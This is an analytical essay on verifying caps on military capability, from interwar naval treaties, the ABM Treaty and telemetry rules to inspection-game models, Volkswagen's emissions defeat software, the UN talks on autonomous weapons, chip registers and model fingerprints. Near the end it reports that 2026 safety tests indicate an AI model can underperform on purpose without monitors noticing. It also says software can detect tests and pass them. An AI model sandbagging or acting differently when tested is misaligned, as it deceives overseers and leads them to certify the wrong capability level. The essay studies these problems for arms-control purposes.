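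The refit broke no treaty in force. Japan had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, and both that treaty and the limits in the 1930 treaty expired at the end of 1936. While those limits applied, the 1930 treaty classed a cruiser by the guns it was "carrying", so it capped only the operating level. A Mogami with 155 mm guns met that definition even if the yard had prepared the ship for larger ones.

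The UK Foreign Office text forbids peacetime preparations to arm merchant ships, apart from stiffening decks for guns of up to 6 inches. The drafters therefore knew how to limit latent capability, but neither treaty applied a similar rule to light cruisers.

The 1936 treaty partly closed this gap. A government had to give four months' notice before a refit that would move a ship into another category, and report other important alterations every January. The other signatories could not veto the refit, but they had time to respond. Japan would have had to announce its new turrets under this rule, but the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* records that Japan and Italy did not sign.

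Japan also refused the 14-inch limit on battleship guns in March 1937, so the limit rose to 16 inches, as the treaty provided. In 1938 the remaining parties raised the limit on battleship displacement from 35,000 tons to 45,000. These clauses protected governments that followed the rules against rivals that did not, but they also let one country outside the treaty raise the limits for every party.

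Naval Gazing (2019) defends the naval treaties' record despite extensive cheating. The strongest evidence for that view is the ships that navies scrapped or never built. By Arms Control Wonk's count, the United States alone gave up 771,000 tons of battleships under the 1922 agreement. Rivals could easily see whether a battleship existed, but 2,500 extra tons in a cruiser's hull were hard to detect.

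### A ban on tests "in an ABM mode"

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range nuclear missiles. Its supporters feared that a country safe from retaliation might be more willing to strike first, and that each side would build more missiles to overcome the other's defences. A 1974 protocol limited each country to one defended site with at most 100 interceptors. But both countries also had many anti-aircraft missiles, and a good enough one might hit a nuclear warhead.

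According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, the parties to the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty agreed not to give non-ABM missiles, launchers or radars the capability to counter strategic missiles, and not to test them "in an ABM mode". The first rule capped latent capability, which an outsider could hardly measure. The second banned tests, which radars and satellites might detect, and few generals would stake a country's defence on an untested system.

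Under the ABM Treaty text published by Fredsakademiet, a Danish peace archive, an interceptor counted as an ABM missile if it was "of a type tested in an ABM mode". A state that tested an anti-aircraft missile against a strategic warhead even once could therefore bring every missile of that type under the treaty's limits.

The treaty did not define such a test, which soon led to a dispute. In 1973 and 1974 the United States observed the radar of a Soviet anti-aircraft system, the SA-5, tracking ballistic missiles in flight. Soviet officials said they were using the radar for safety and measurement on the test range, which the treaty permitted. The tracking stopped soon after the United States raised the matter in 1975. In 1978 the two governments agreed on a definition. For interceptors, it depended on whether the missile had tried to hit a strategic missile or a target that flew like one.

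Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000) describes most of the American complaints in the treaty's first fifteen years as falling into "gray" areas, which the two sides cleared up with agreed statements of this kind. They could do this privately in the Standing Consultative Commission, a permanent joint body of a kind the naval powers had lacked.

### The line drawn in 1997

In the 1990s both countries wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, such as the Scuds that Iraq had fired in 1991. They needed to distinguish these theatre defences, which were legal, from the strategic defences that the treaty limited. In September 1997 they signed two agreed statements with Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, according to the Acronym Institute.

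The first covered interceptors with speeds of up to 3 kilometres per second. These were legal as long as nobody tested them against a target faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. The second covered faster interceptors. Its main terms were the same limits on targets, a ban on space-based interceptors for theatre defence, and a yearly exchange of detailed information about plans (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

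The limits on a target's range and speed are physically linked. Ignoring air resistance, a missile needs a launch speed of at least about 7.9 × √(2s ÷ (1 + s)) kilometres per second, where s is the sine of half the angle that the flight spans at the Earth's centre. For a range of 3,500 kilometres, s is 0.27 and the minimum speed is about 5.2 kilometres per second. For an intercontinental range of 10,000 kilometres, s is 0.71 and the minimum is about 7.2. Radar can measure a target's speed, so a tester who understated its range would have to explain why it flew so fast.

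The limits applied to the test, so they did not determine what the interceptor could do. An interceptor travelling at 3 kilometres per second that meets a permitted target head-on closes at 8 kilometres per second. Against an intercontinental warhead it would close at about 10. Intercepting the warhead is harder, but success against the permitted target would make it seem more achievable, and better radar data could reduce the difference in difficulty without any change to the interceptor.

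The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 1997) reproduces a definition that closed a loophole by preventing states from relabelling interceptor missiles for awkward tests. A missile counted as an interceptor in all its launches if a state had developed it or declared it as one, or had tested it "even once" against a ballistic target.

The limits were weakest for faster interceptors, because each country would judge for itself whether its own complied with the ABM Treaty. The presidents offered some reassurance by announcing that neither side planned to test such an interceptor against a ballistic target before April 1999 (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1997), but either government could change its plans.

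The statements never took effect. Russia's parliament approved them in 2000, but President Bill Clinton did not submit them to the Senate, where many Republicans wanted a national missile defence. The United States did not need to evade the cap, because the ABM Treaty allowed it to withdraw on six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave that notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002.

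### Telemetry and encryption

During a test flight, sensors on a missile measure its acceleration, fuel use and temperature and record when each stage separates. The missile radios these readings, called telemetry, to engineers on the ground because they can't count on recovering it intact. Anyone with a receiver in range can record the signal. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union listened to each other's tests from ships, aircraft and ground stations.

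The readings let a foreign analyst work out the mass of missile parts that nobody outside the country had seen. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the engine in a missile's last section produces 10,000 newtons of thrust. If the section's accelerometer reads 5 metres per second squared, its mass is 10,000 ÷ 5, or 2,000 kilograms. When the section releases a dummy warhead, the reading rises to 5.56. The remaining mass is therefore about 1,800 kilograms, which means the warhead weighed about 200 kilograms.

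When a missile's telemetry is encrypted, radar can still follow its path and count the objects it releases, but analysts lose the acceleration and fuel data, and so their best estimates of weight. The Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry in the 1970s.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 allowed each side one new type of light intercontinental missile. A missile counted as new if, among other things, its launch weight or throw-weight (the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases them) differed by more than 5% from that of an existing missile. Each side could encrypt telemetry unless doing so impeded verification of the treaty, but the two governments interpreted this condition differently.

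The United States and the Soviet Union soon clashed over whether the SS-25 missile complied with SALT II. Soviet officials called it a modernised SS-13, while American officials called it a second new type, which the treaty prohibited. Telemetry could have helped settle whether the missile differed from the SS-13 by more than the permitted 5%, but the Soviet Union had encrypted much of the data. When Soviet officials asked which readings the Americans needed, the Americans would not specify, because the answer would have shown what they could intercept and interpret. SALT II never formally entered into force, and President Reagan abandoned its limits in 1986.

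START, signed in 1991, had much stricter rules on telemetry. With limited exceptions, it banned encryption, jamming and other ways of denying access to the data, including storing it in a capsule for later recovery. After each flight test, the launching country also had to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. Analysts could use the data to help check compliance with the treaty's cap of 3,600 metric tons on the total throw-weight of each side's missiles.

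New START, in force from 2011, dropped the cap on throw-weight and relaxed the telemetry rules. The two sides exchanged data on an equal number of launches, up to five a year each, and each side chose which of its own launches to share. A government could therefore share data from five routine flights and withhold data from the first test of a new design. The treaty also had no general ban on encrypting telemetry.

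The exchange of telemetry under New START ended in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February and the United States stopped providing telemetry in June. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force. Its limits on deployed warheads and launchers lapsed, along with its inspections and the two countries' promise not to interfere with each other's monitoring satellites.

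A separate 1988 agreement, which has no expiry date, requires the United States and Russia to announce launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles at least 24 hours ahead, with the launch and impact areas. Observers can still use this notice to monitor launches with radar, satellites and radio receivers, but neither government has to send its telemetry in a readable form.

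### What an inspector could measure, and what software lacks

Four conditions made these limits easier to check, though none of the treaties met them all equally well.

| | Warships | Missiles and missile defences | Software that controls a weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical quantity | Weight, length and gun calibre | Speed, range and throw-weight | None that tracks skill; a score depends on the chosen test |
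| Few places to build or test | Large shipyards | Known test ranges | Many computers can run simulated tests |
| Tests visible from outside | Ships sail in the open, though their exact weight is hard to judge | Radar sees the flight, and receivers pick up the telemetry | Only live trials, and these do not show which version is running |
| Agreed data exchange | Declared tonnage and dimensions | Recordings under START, and selected launches under New START | Possible, but hard to check for completeness |

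The caliber of a 203 mm gun can be measured the same way in any navy, whatever the gun's design, but the accuracy of an AI program depends on the test data. A program that finds 90% of the tanks in one set of photographs may find 60% in another. Two governments could agree on a test set, but a developer who knew its contents could train a model to do well or badly on it.

Software changes also give rivals much less warning. Japan's four cruisers needed dockyard work between January 1939 and April 1940, and anyone who saw the ships afterwards could count the guns. A technician could switch on the autonomous function of the hypothetical Wren drone by changing one setting, and the drone would look the same. A rule like the 1936 one, which required four months' notice before a refit, could formally cover such a change, but a rival would be unlikely to detect a failure to give notice.

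Inspectors can still measure physical features of weapons, such as a drone's range, its payload and the number of aircraft on a base, and proposed inspections of AI chips and data centres would measure similar quantities earlier in development. Limits on these quantities would constrain how much damage a badly controlled system could do. But autonomy can increase without changing any of them, as the interchangeable mission software of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft shows.

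## Why a developer hides the true operating level

The governments that understated the weight of their warships wanted heavier ships than the treaties allowed. A developer of military AI may likewise hide a system's operating level because it wants more capability than the cap allows. But a developer that has followed the rules may also have something to hide, so intrusive inspections can give it good reason to refuse access even if they deter others from cheating.

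### Motives for concealment

An approval gate itself gives developers a motive to hide an upgrade, because review delays its release. Suppose the makers of the Wren, the invented armed drone, write an update that lets one operator supervise six drones instead of two. If they report it as a material change, it goes to a review that may last months, but if they call it a bug fix, crews can have it next week. The makers may sincerely believe the update is safe, and they face more pressure to avoid review if a competitor doesn't wait for it.

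A developer may also want to keep a lead. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes how states in peacetime choose between showing a secret capability for political advantage and hiding it so that it still works in a war. States are more likely to show it when they could duplicate the capability and when they doubt that the enemy can counter it. Targeting software fits the second condition badly, since an enemy who knows how it recognises a tank can disguise its tanks. The expected size of the lead also matters. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on both sides accepting parity, whereas an AI race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint.

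An audit can itself threaten the side being inspected. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that for any deal to work, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating risky, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. Sometimes no level of access meets both requirements, and then no deal is possible even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race. On this account, Iraq had nothing to hide after the 1991 Gulf War but obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein.

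Armed forces also avoid using some radar and jammer settings in peacetime, so that an enemy cannot study them and prepare a response. *JP 3-13.1*, the American doctrine on electronic warfare, calls these settings "wartime reserve modes". The Wren's switched-off targeting function could serve as one. Its owners would then have a military reason, apart from any cap, never to run the function on a range where foreign sensors might observe it.

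The last motive is to conceal past breaches. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) explains that between 1991 and 2003, both further revelations about Iraq's weapons programmes and continued denial by its leaders made the lifting of sanctions unlikely. Iraq also could not prove that it had stopped, because it had destroyed both weapons and records. A developer that exceeded a cap last year but now complies is in a similar position, because an honest account of its current operating level invites questions about the past.

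These motives can produce the same behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 developers are cheating and nine of them obstruct inspectors. Half of the 90 honest developers also obstruct them to protect secrets. Inspectors would then meet 54 obstructive developers, of whom only nine, or one in six, had broken the rule. The Iraqi case shows how harmful the wrong inference can be. Coe and Vaynman count the failure of inspections to reassure the world among the causes of the 2003 war.

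### The opposite motive: overstating capability

A developer that wants a contract has reason to exaggerate its system's capabilities. The software suppliers for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft have the same incentive, because their full fee depends on what their product can do.

Exaggeration can also serve a government that wants to impress a rival. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure*, which studies how governments reveal military capabilities for strategic effect, includes the Homing Overlay Experiment as a case study. In these four tests, in 1983 and 1984, the US Army tried to hit a mock nuclear warhead with an interceptor. The GAO, Congress's audit agency, reported in 1994 that the Army had prepared to blow up the target if the interceptor passed close by without hitting it, so that Soviet observers would believe it had hit. The Army never carried out the deception and dropped the plan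 before the fourth test, which succeeded. A staged hit would also have misled any member of Congress who voted to fund missile defence without knowing about the explosives.

A company can have both motives at once. A supplier might tell an air force that its software finds the right vehicle in 85 of 100 trials and tell a treaty inspector that it does so in 45. The supplier would then have to keep two sets of figures, and an inspector who could read the sales documents might notice the difference.

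### When concealment pays

Economists and mathematicians have studied this problem since the 1960s as an inspection game, in which one party checks whether another keeps to a rule. A simple version needs four quantities. Running above the cap is worth *G* to the developer, and getting caught costs *L*. An audit happens with probability *q* and, if it happens, detects the breach with probability *d*. If the developer keeps the gain even when auditors catch it, concealment pays on average when

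G > q × d × L.

Suppose *G* is 100 and *L* is 400. Deterrence then requires *q* × *d* to be above 0.25. If an audit detects only one breach in five, *d* is 0.2, and even auditing every system produces an expected loss of 80 (0.2 × 400), which is less than the gain of 100. No audit rate is high enough to deter a breach, so a government that doubled its inspections would spend more without deterring anyone.

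The result changes if the developer forfeits the gain when auditors catch it. Concealment is then worthwhile when *q* × *d* is below *G* ÷ (*G* + *L*). With the same numbers, this threshold is 100 ÷ 500, or 0.20. Auditing every system would leave the developer indifferent between concealment and disclosure, and slightly better detection would deter concealment.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, gives an example of each kind. A passenger caught without a ticket on the Munich transport network pays a fine but still gains the unpaid fare. A state caught violating an arms treaty is sanctioned and gains nothing. Military AI could be either kind. If inspectors find a forbidden function before anyone has used it and make the owner remove it, the owner loses most of the gain, but an army that has already won a battle with the function keeps that gain.

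The model rests on several assumptions, and some of them flatter the auditor:

- The developer compares average gains and losses. A cautious one might comply at lower odds of detection, while one that expects to lose a war might ignore the penalty altogether.
- It knows the odds. If it believes that *d* is 0.02 when the true figure is 0.3, it will cheat anyway, and the auditors will catch it without having deterred it.
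- Every detected breach brings the full loss. If the authorities excuse half of them, *L* falls to 200 on average, and *q* × *d* has to exceed 0.5.
- There is one audit. Two independent audits, each with a detection probability of 0.2, would catch the breach with probability 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which is enough. But they have to take place while the developer earns the same gain of 100. If it earns another 100 before each audit, cheating keeps paying. The audits must also be able to fail independently. Software that recognises a test will pass it every time.
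- Auditors never accuse an honest developer.

Avenhaus relaxes the last assumption by allowing for false accusations. Suppose an audit wrongly accuses a compliant developer 5% of the time, and clearing its name costs 100. Compliance then costs 5 on average, which makes it slightly less attractive. In the version where the gain is forfeited, the detection probability needed to deter cheating rises from 0.20 to 0.21 if an audit is certain to take place.

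False alarms also give the inspector a reason to stop auditing when everyone complies, because an audit can then only cause trouble. But if audits stop, cheating becomes worthwhile again. Avenhaus shows that the inspector can escape this cycle by credibly committing in advance to a testing procedure. A budget office may still judge inspectors by what they find. In 1997 Munich's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. But if inspectors checked every passenger, everyone would pay and there would be no fines to collect. An audit office that deters well will likewise find few violations to justify its budget.

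### Volkswagen's test mode

The best documented case of software behaving differently under test comes from Volkswagen's cars. The company accepted the main facts as true in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017.

In 2006 Volkswagen's engineers were designing a diesel engine for the United States, where stricter limits on nitrogen oxides were about to take effect. Their supervisors realised that they could not meet the limits with a car that enough Americans would buy. The engineers instead wrote software that detected the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers through a published pattern of speeds. The car met the limits during the test, but on the road the software cut back the emissions controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the permitted amount. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the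 notice of violation, which lists what the software used to detect the test: the position of the steering wheel, the speed, how long the engine had run and the air pressure.

The gain could be mundane. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, made a larger engine inject less exhaust-cleaning fluid when the car was on the road, which allowed a smaller fluid tank and left more room in the boot.

In 2012 some Volkswagen cars developed hardware failures. Engineers suspected that these cars were stuck in test mode, which strained the exhaust system. They made the deception more precise, so that the car started in road mode and switched to test mode only when it recognised a test, partly by detecting that the steering wheel did not turn. Volkswagen added the new function to older cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that the update was an improvement. Regression tests would not have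 exposed the change, because the cars still passed every test they had passed before.

The regulators' routine checks did not find the problem. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tested only a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars, and they measured emissions on the road as well as in the laboratory. Two of the three cars, both Volkswagens, emitted up to about 40 times the limit.

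Volkswagen employees learned of these results around March 2014. The California Air Resources Board (CARB) then spent more than a year asking the company increasingly specific questions, and the company gave false explanations, blaming driving patterns among other things. When the regulators threatened to refuse certificates for the 2016 models, supervisors approved a script for continuing the concealment. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told CARB that some cars treated emissions differently on the rollers than on the road. Two weeks later a supervisor admitted that the software existed. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university's analysis with raising the questions that led the agencies to investigate.

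About 590,000 cars had the software, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, on top of the roughly $11 billion it had already agreed to pay in compensation and environmental payments. The total was roughly $26,000 per car. The Justice Department also announced charges against six executives and employees in *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

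In the model's terms, *q* was close to 1, because every group of cars had to pass the test before the company could sell it, and *L* was enormous. The scheme still lasted nine years because the standard test had almost no chance of detecting it. Supervisors also knew roughly how much the company could lose. In April 2014, employees gave one of them a presentation on the possible fines per vehicle, but the concealment continued for another 16 months. By then the company had already committed years of violations, so stopping would not have removed the loss.

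Two differences limit the comparison with weapons. Volkswagen's software made the cars look better under test, whereas a developer evading a capability cap would want its system to look worse. The researchers also needed only three ordinary cars and a public road, while an independent laboratory cannot test a military drone unless an armed force lends it one.

### Who is hiding what, and from whom

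When a company hides how its product operates, many people inside it know. Volkswagen's engineers objected to the software used to cheat emissions tests in 2006 and again in 2013, and an outside engineering firm, IAV, agreed to pay $35 million for helping to design it, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Volkswagen*. A regulator can question such people, seize documents and go to court. A weapons supplier may also hide its system's operating level from its customer, for instance to avoid another acceptance test after an update.

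A military programme hides information from officials on its own side, such as testers, lawyers and legislators. Much of this secrecy is legal, which makes improper concealment harder to recognise. The programme also loses less than a company would if the concealment is discovered. A defence ministry might punish a programme manager who misreported an upgrade, but it is unlikely to give up a weapon for being more capable than reported. Since the ministry keeps the gain, the first version of the model usually applies.

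States hide their weapons from other states, and no court can order them to open a laboratory. Coe and Vaynman find that Britain resisted inspections between the world wars because it feared they would reveal military weakness, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. A state that is found out faces whatever response its rivals choose, such as sanctions, a matching build-up or an attack. The rivals may also do nothing, or take the same steps against a state that has complied.

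The AI system can also cause a false result. OpenAI's safety tests of Astra in 2026 indicate that a model can score below its ability without monitors noticing, so an honest developer might certify the wrong level. Fines and whistleblowers would help little, because no person would be hiding anything.

### Remedies, by the term they change

**Penalties** raise *L*. The table gives the loss at which a developer would no longer find a gain of 100 worth the risk.

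| Audit rate (*q*) | Detection per audit (*d*) | Loss needed if the gain is kept | Loss needed if it is forfeited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 5,000 | 4,900 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 900 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 500 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 250 | 150 |

When detection is poor, the penalty has to be so large that few governments would impose it on a main supplier, let alone on themselves. Taking back the gain lowers the required loss by only 100, which matters a lot in the last row but hardly at all in the first. Heavy penalties also make people more afraid to admit a past breach, and people who fear discovery work harder to prevent it. According to the Justice Department, some Volkswagen employees destroyed documents, and the company was convicted of obstruction of justice as a result.

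Surprise tests raise *d* if the test itself is unexpected, not only its timing. An unannounced visit that ran the usual trials would not have caught Volkswagen, whose software recognised them. A week after its notice of violation, EPA announced that it would screen for such software and told manufacturers that it might require additional tests. Regular fare dodgers similarly recognise ticket inspectors and get away. For a weapon, testers could vary the terrain, the targets and the length of a trial so that neither the software nor its operators could tell a test from a mission. Shorter notice makes it harder to protect secrets, because a base has less time to cover up equipment that has nothing to do with the cap.

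**In-service data** would probably raise *d* more than any other remedy, because a developer would have to falsify the records to hide a capability that had been used. The road measurements exposed Volkswagen in this way. Regular data also lead to earlier discovery, which reduces the gain from cheating. In another of Avenhaus's models, a violator's profit grows with each day it goes undetected, so even imperfect checks during the year are useful before a thorough one at the end. But operating records would show a rival how an army fights. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology does not always make agreements easier, because the same information can give the other side a military advantage. In-service data therefore suit a ministry checking its own supplier better than two adversaries checking each other.

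**Whistleblower protection** adds a chance of detection that does not depend on the audit. In the example where audits are certain and detect one breach in five, an independent chance of just over 6% that an insider reports the breach raises the total chance of detection above 0.25. That should be easy to reach in a programme with hundreds of staff, if they have a safe way to report. Volkswagen's engineers objected to supervisors, who overruled them, and the company reorganised its whistleblower system as part of its later reforms. In a secret weapons programme, staff would have to report to someone with clearance, such as an inspector general or a congressional committee. Between rival states, whistleblowing may not work at all, because an engineer who reports to a foreign inspector risks a charge of treason.

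**Safe disclosure** leaves all four terms unchanged but reduces the penalty for developers who promptly admit a breach. Suppose an update unexpectedly takes the Wren above its cap, and leaving it in place would be worth a further 30 to the makers. If an audit is certain and has a 0.2 probability of detecting the breach, silence brings an expected penalty of 80, for a net loss of 50. The makers will stay silent if admitting the breach brings the full penalty of 400, but they will report it if prompt admission brings a penalty of only 40.

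In the Volkswagen settlement, the reward came too late to have this effect. The Justice Department noted that the company had not voluntarily disclosed the scheme, but still took about 20% off the minimum recommended fine of $17.1 billion because the company cooperated with the investigation. It then credited the $11 billion the company was already paying. A discount for cooperating after discovery encourages a company to help investigators, but gives it little reason to disclose a violation before they find it.

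Developers could also abuse leniency. If the penalty after confessing were always 40, a developer could deliberately run above the cap, gain 100, confess and keep 60. The reduced penalty should therefore apply only to breaches that the developer reports soon after finding them, and the developer should have to give up the gain. Leniency also has to be predictable. Iraq's leaders could not expect an honest account to end the sanctions, so they had little reason to give one.

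## Checking a cap on military AI between states

States that wanted to cap each other's military AI would need a way to look for breaches. As of early December 2026, none of the main diplomatic efforts on military AI provides for inspections. Researchers have proposed technical ways to check compliance with AI agreements, but most concern large data centres, whereas the AI in an armed drone can run on a chip that fits in a hand.

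### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running effort takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts met formally for 30 days to discuss the elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapon systems.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (December 2025 draft) relied on each state to check itself. A state should review a weapon's legality before deploying it, and review any later modification that significantly affects how it identifies, selects and attacks targets. It should restrict the scale of an operation, including the number of attacks a weapon can make on its own, but would choose that number itself. It must also have an internal mechanism for investigating possible violations of the laws of war. States could voluntarily exchange their legal-review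 practices, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, but no clause let one state inspect another.

The group adopted a weaker version on the night of 4 September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final text no longer referred to design and development, predictability, reliability or traceability. Traceability would have mattered most to an inspector, who needs records showing how a weapon came to attack a target. A paragraph on manufacturing had already been removed. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, the chair explains that some delegations rejected the word "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had. Turkey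 stated for the record that the report should not be read as requiring states to share source code or training data.

The text is stricter than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 in one respect. According to a United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair told delegates that the text defines an autonomous weapon by what a system "is capable of", not by the purpose it was designed for. The Wren, the invented drone with its targeting function switched off, would probably count as autonomous under this definition, whereas the American directive's definition depends on how a weapon's makers intend it to work. But a state can apply a capability test to a rival's drone only if it knows what the drone could do, and the text gives it no right to find out.

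At a review conference in November, members then had to decide what to do with the text. Before the conference, 70 of the treaty's 128 members supported negotiating binding rules, by Human Rights Watch's count. Brazil, Austria and five other countries formally proposed such negotiations, but the CCW works by consensus, so any member can block a decision (CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Russia had told a preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control (United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). The United States and Israel also opposed binding rules (Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*).

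On 21 November the conference gave the experts two more years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding treaty was "still open", and the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity (Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)). Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would not settle the remaining disputes.

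The legal status of the instrument matters less for verification than its contents. A binding protocol that followed the September text would still leave each state to inspect itself. Reuters reports that some observers want a new process, outside the CCW, that a few governments could not block. Such a process might produce stronger rules, perhaps even inspections, but the military powers that most need to check each other could decline to join.

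### The 2023 declaration and the US-China dialogue

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and revised it that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, though not China or Russia. Endorsing states promise to carry out legal reviews, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, test systems throughout their lives and keep the ability to switch them off. These promises, which resemble the Pentagon's own rules, are not legally binding, and each government judges its own compliance.

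China and the United States have a separate dialogue on AI. On 25 September 2026 the White House announced regular exchanges on its risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026)). On 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent outlined plans for the dialogue but did not say whether the channel was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

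The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either government would convince the other that an AI agent had entered the other's infrastructure by accident. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding by letting a government give that assurance quickly, but the other government would still have to decide whether to believe it.

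Bessent also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help later inspectors more than the hotline would, because two governments that measure a model's abilities differently would struggle to agree on whether it exceeds a cap.

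After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). As he describes it, this restricts how AI is used, but loosely enough that a general could order an offensive in person and leave thousands of drones to pick the targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Trump separately announced "joint guardrails" on AI, again without details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

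Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP before the meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". If he is right, engineers have time to develop ways to verify compliance with such a treaty, though they may struggle to get funding.

### Counting chips and finding data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, most of which could work even if another failed. The first uses security features inside AI chips. Two more use separate devices that inspectors would attach to the chips, and the last three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. The analysis covers AI that runs on thousands of advanced chips. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has not been tested against a determined attacker.

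All the hardware methods depend on knowing where the chips are. A chip register could work like this:

1. Factories record the serial number of every advanced chip and the first buyer.
2. Owners declare where they keep the chips and report sales, breakdowns and moves.
3. Inspectors visit a random selection of sites and compare serial numbers with the register. Between visits, a chip can answer a coded signal from a trusted server nearby. Since nothing travels faster than light, a reply within 4 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 600 kilometres away.
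4. Analysts search satellite images and electricity records for data centres that nobody declared.

The last step works because large training runs use a lot of power. Suppose a treaty caps a run at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A developer would need about 29,000 chips to reach the cap in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes. The building would need a substation and large cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph.

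A register would show how much computing power a country has declared, but not what the chips are doing. It would also miss smuggled chips, chips sold before it began and any a state made in an undeclared factory. Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few of the American chips available to them because they were trying to build their own, so a register that relied on American suppliers would cover less of China's computing power each year. Satellite searches and site visits are possible with current technology, but the register would need cooperation from the chipmakers and the governments that control them.

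### Checking what the chips compute

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes a way to check training runs. The title refers to Chinchilla, a language model from DeepMind. The method relies on the fact that training gradually changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

Software built into each chip would occasionally save a trace of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the code and copies of the model saved at intervals. Inspectors would later pick chips at random and ask the developer to match their traces to a declared run. To test the record, they would repeat short stretches of the training and check whether one saved copy led to the next. They could do this in a secure room at the developer's site, so the data never left.

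Random sampling makes the method practical for large runs. If a country has 100,000 chips and used 1,000 of them for a forbidden run, a random sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 1,000. But if the run used only ten chips, inspectors would have to examine about 26,000 for the same chance.

If the chips and records are genuine, this method can establish how much training a model received and on what data. It can't detect training on hidden chips, and it reveals little about how people use the finished model. Identical calculations can also give slightly different results on different chips, so inspectors would have to allow some error without letting a cheat exploit it. Shavit's paper describes a design that isn't yet ready for a treaty to adopt.

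The attached devices that Baker and colleagues discuss could reduce the need to trust the chip. A recorder on the network cables could sample the traffic for inspectors to compare with the declared work. Sensors could track the chips' power use, which tends to follow different patterns when a model is training and when it is answering users. A developer might still disguise one kind of work as another, and the host country would want proof that the devices were not sending its secrets abroad.

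### Is the tested model the one in service?

A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of, say, 64 characters that a standard formula produces from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string.

For the Wren, the check would have five steps:

1. The makers fix a version of the software, including the model's weights and every setting.
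2. Inspectors compute its fingerprint and test that version against the cap.
3. If it passes, they put the fingerprint on an approved list.
4. When a Wren in service starts up, a security chip computes the fingerprint of whatever the drone has loaded and signs the result with a secret key.
5. An inspector picks drones at random and compares their signed fingerprints with the list.

The fingerprint has to include the settings. Otherwise, a crew could switch on the autonomous function without changing the fingerprint.

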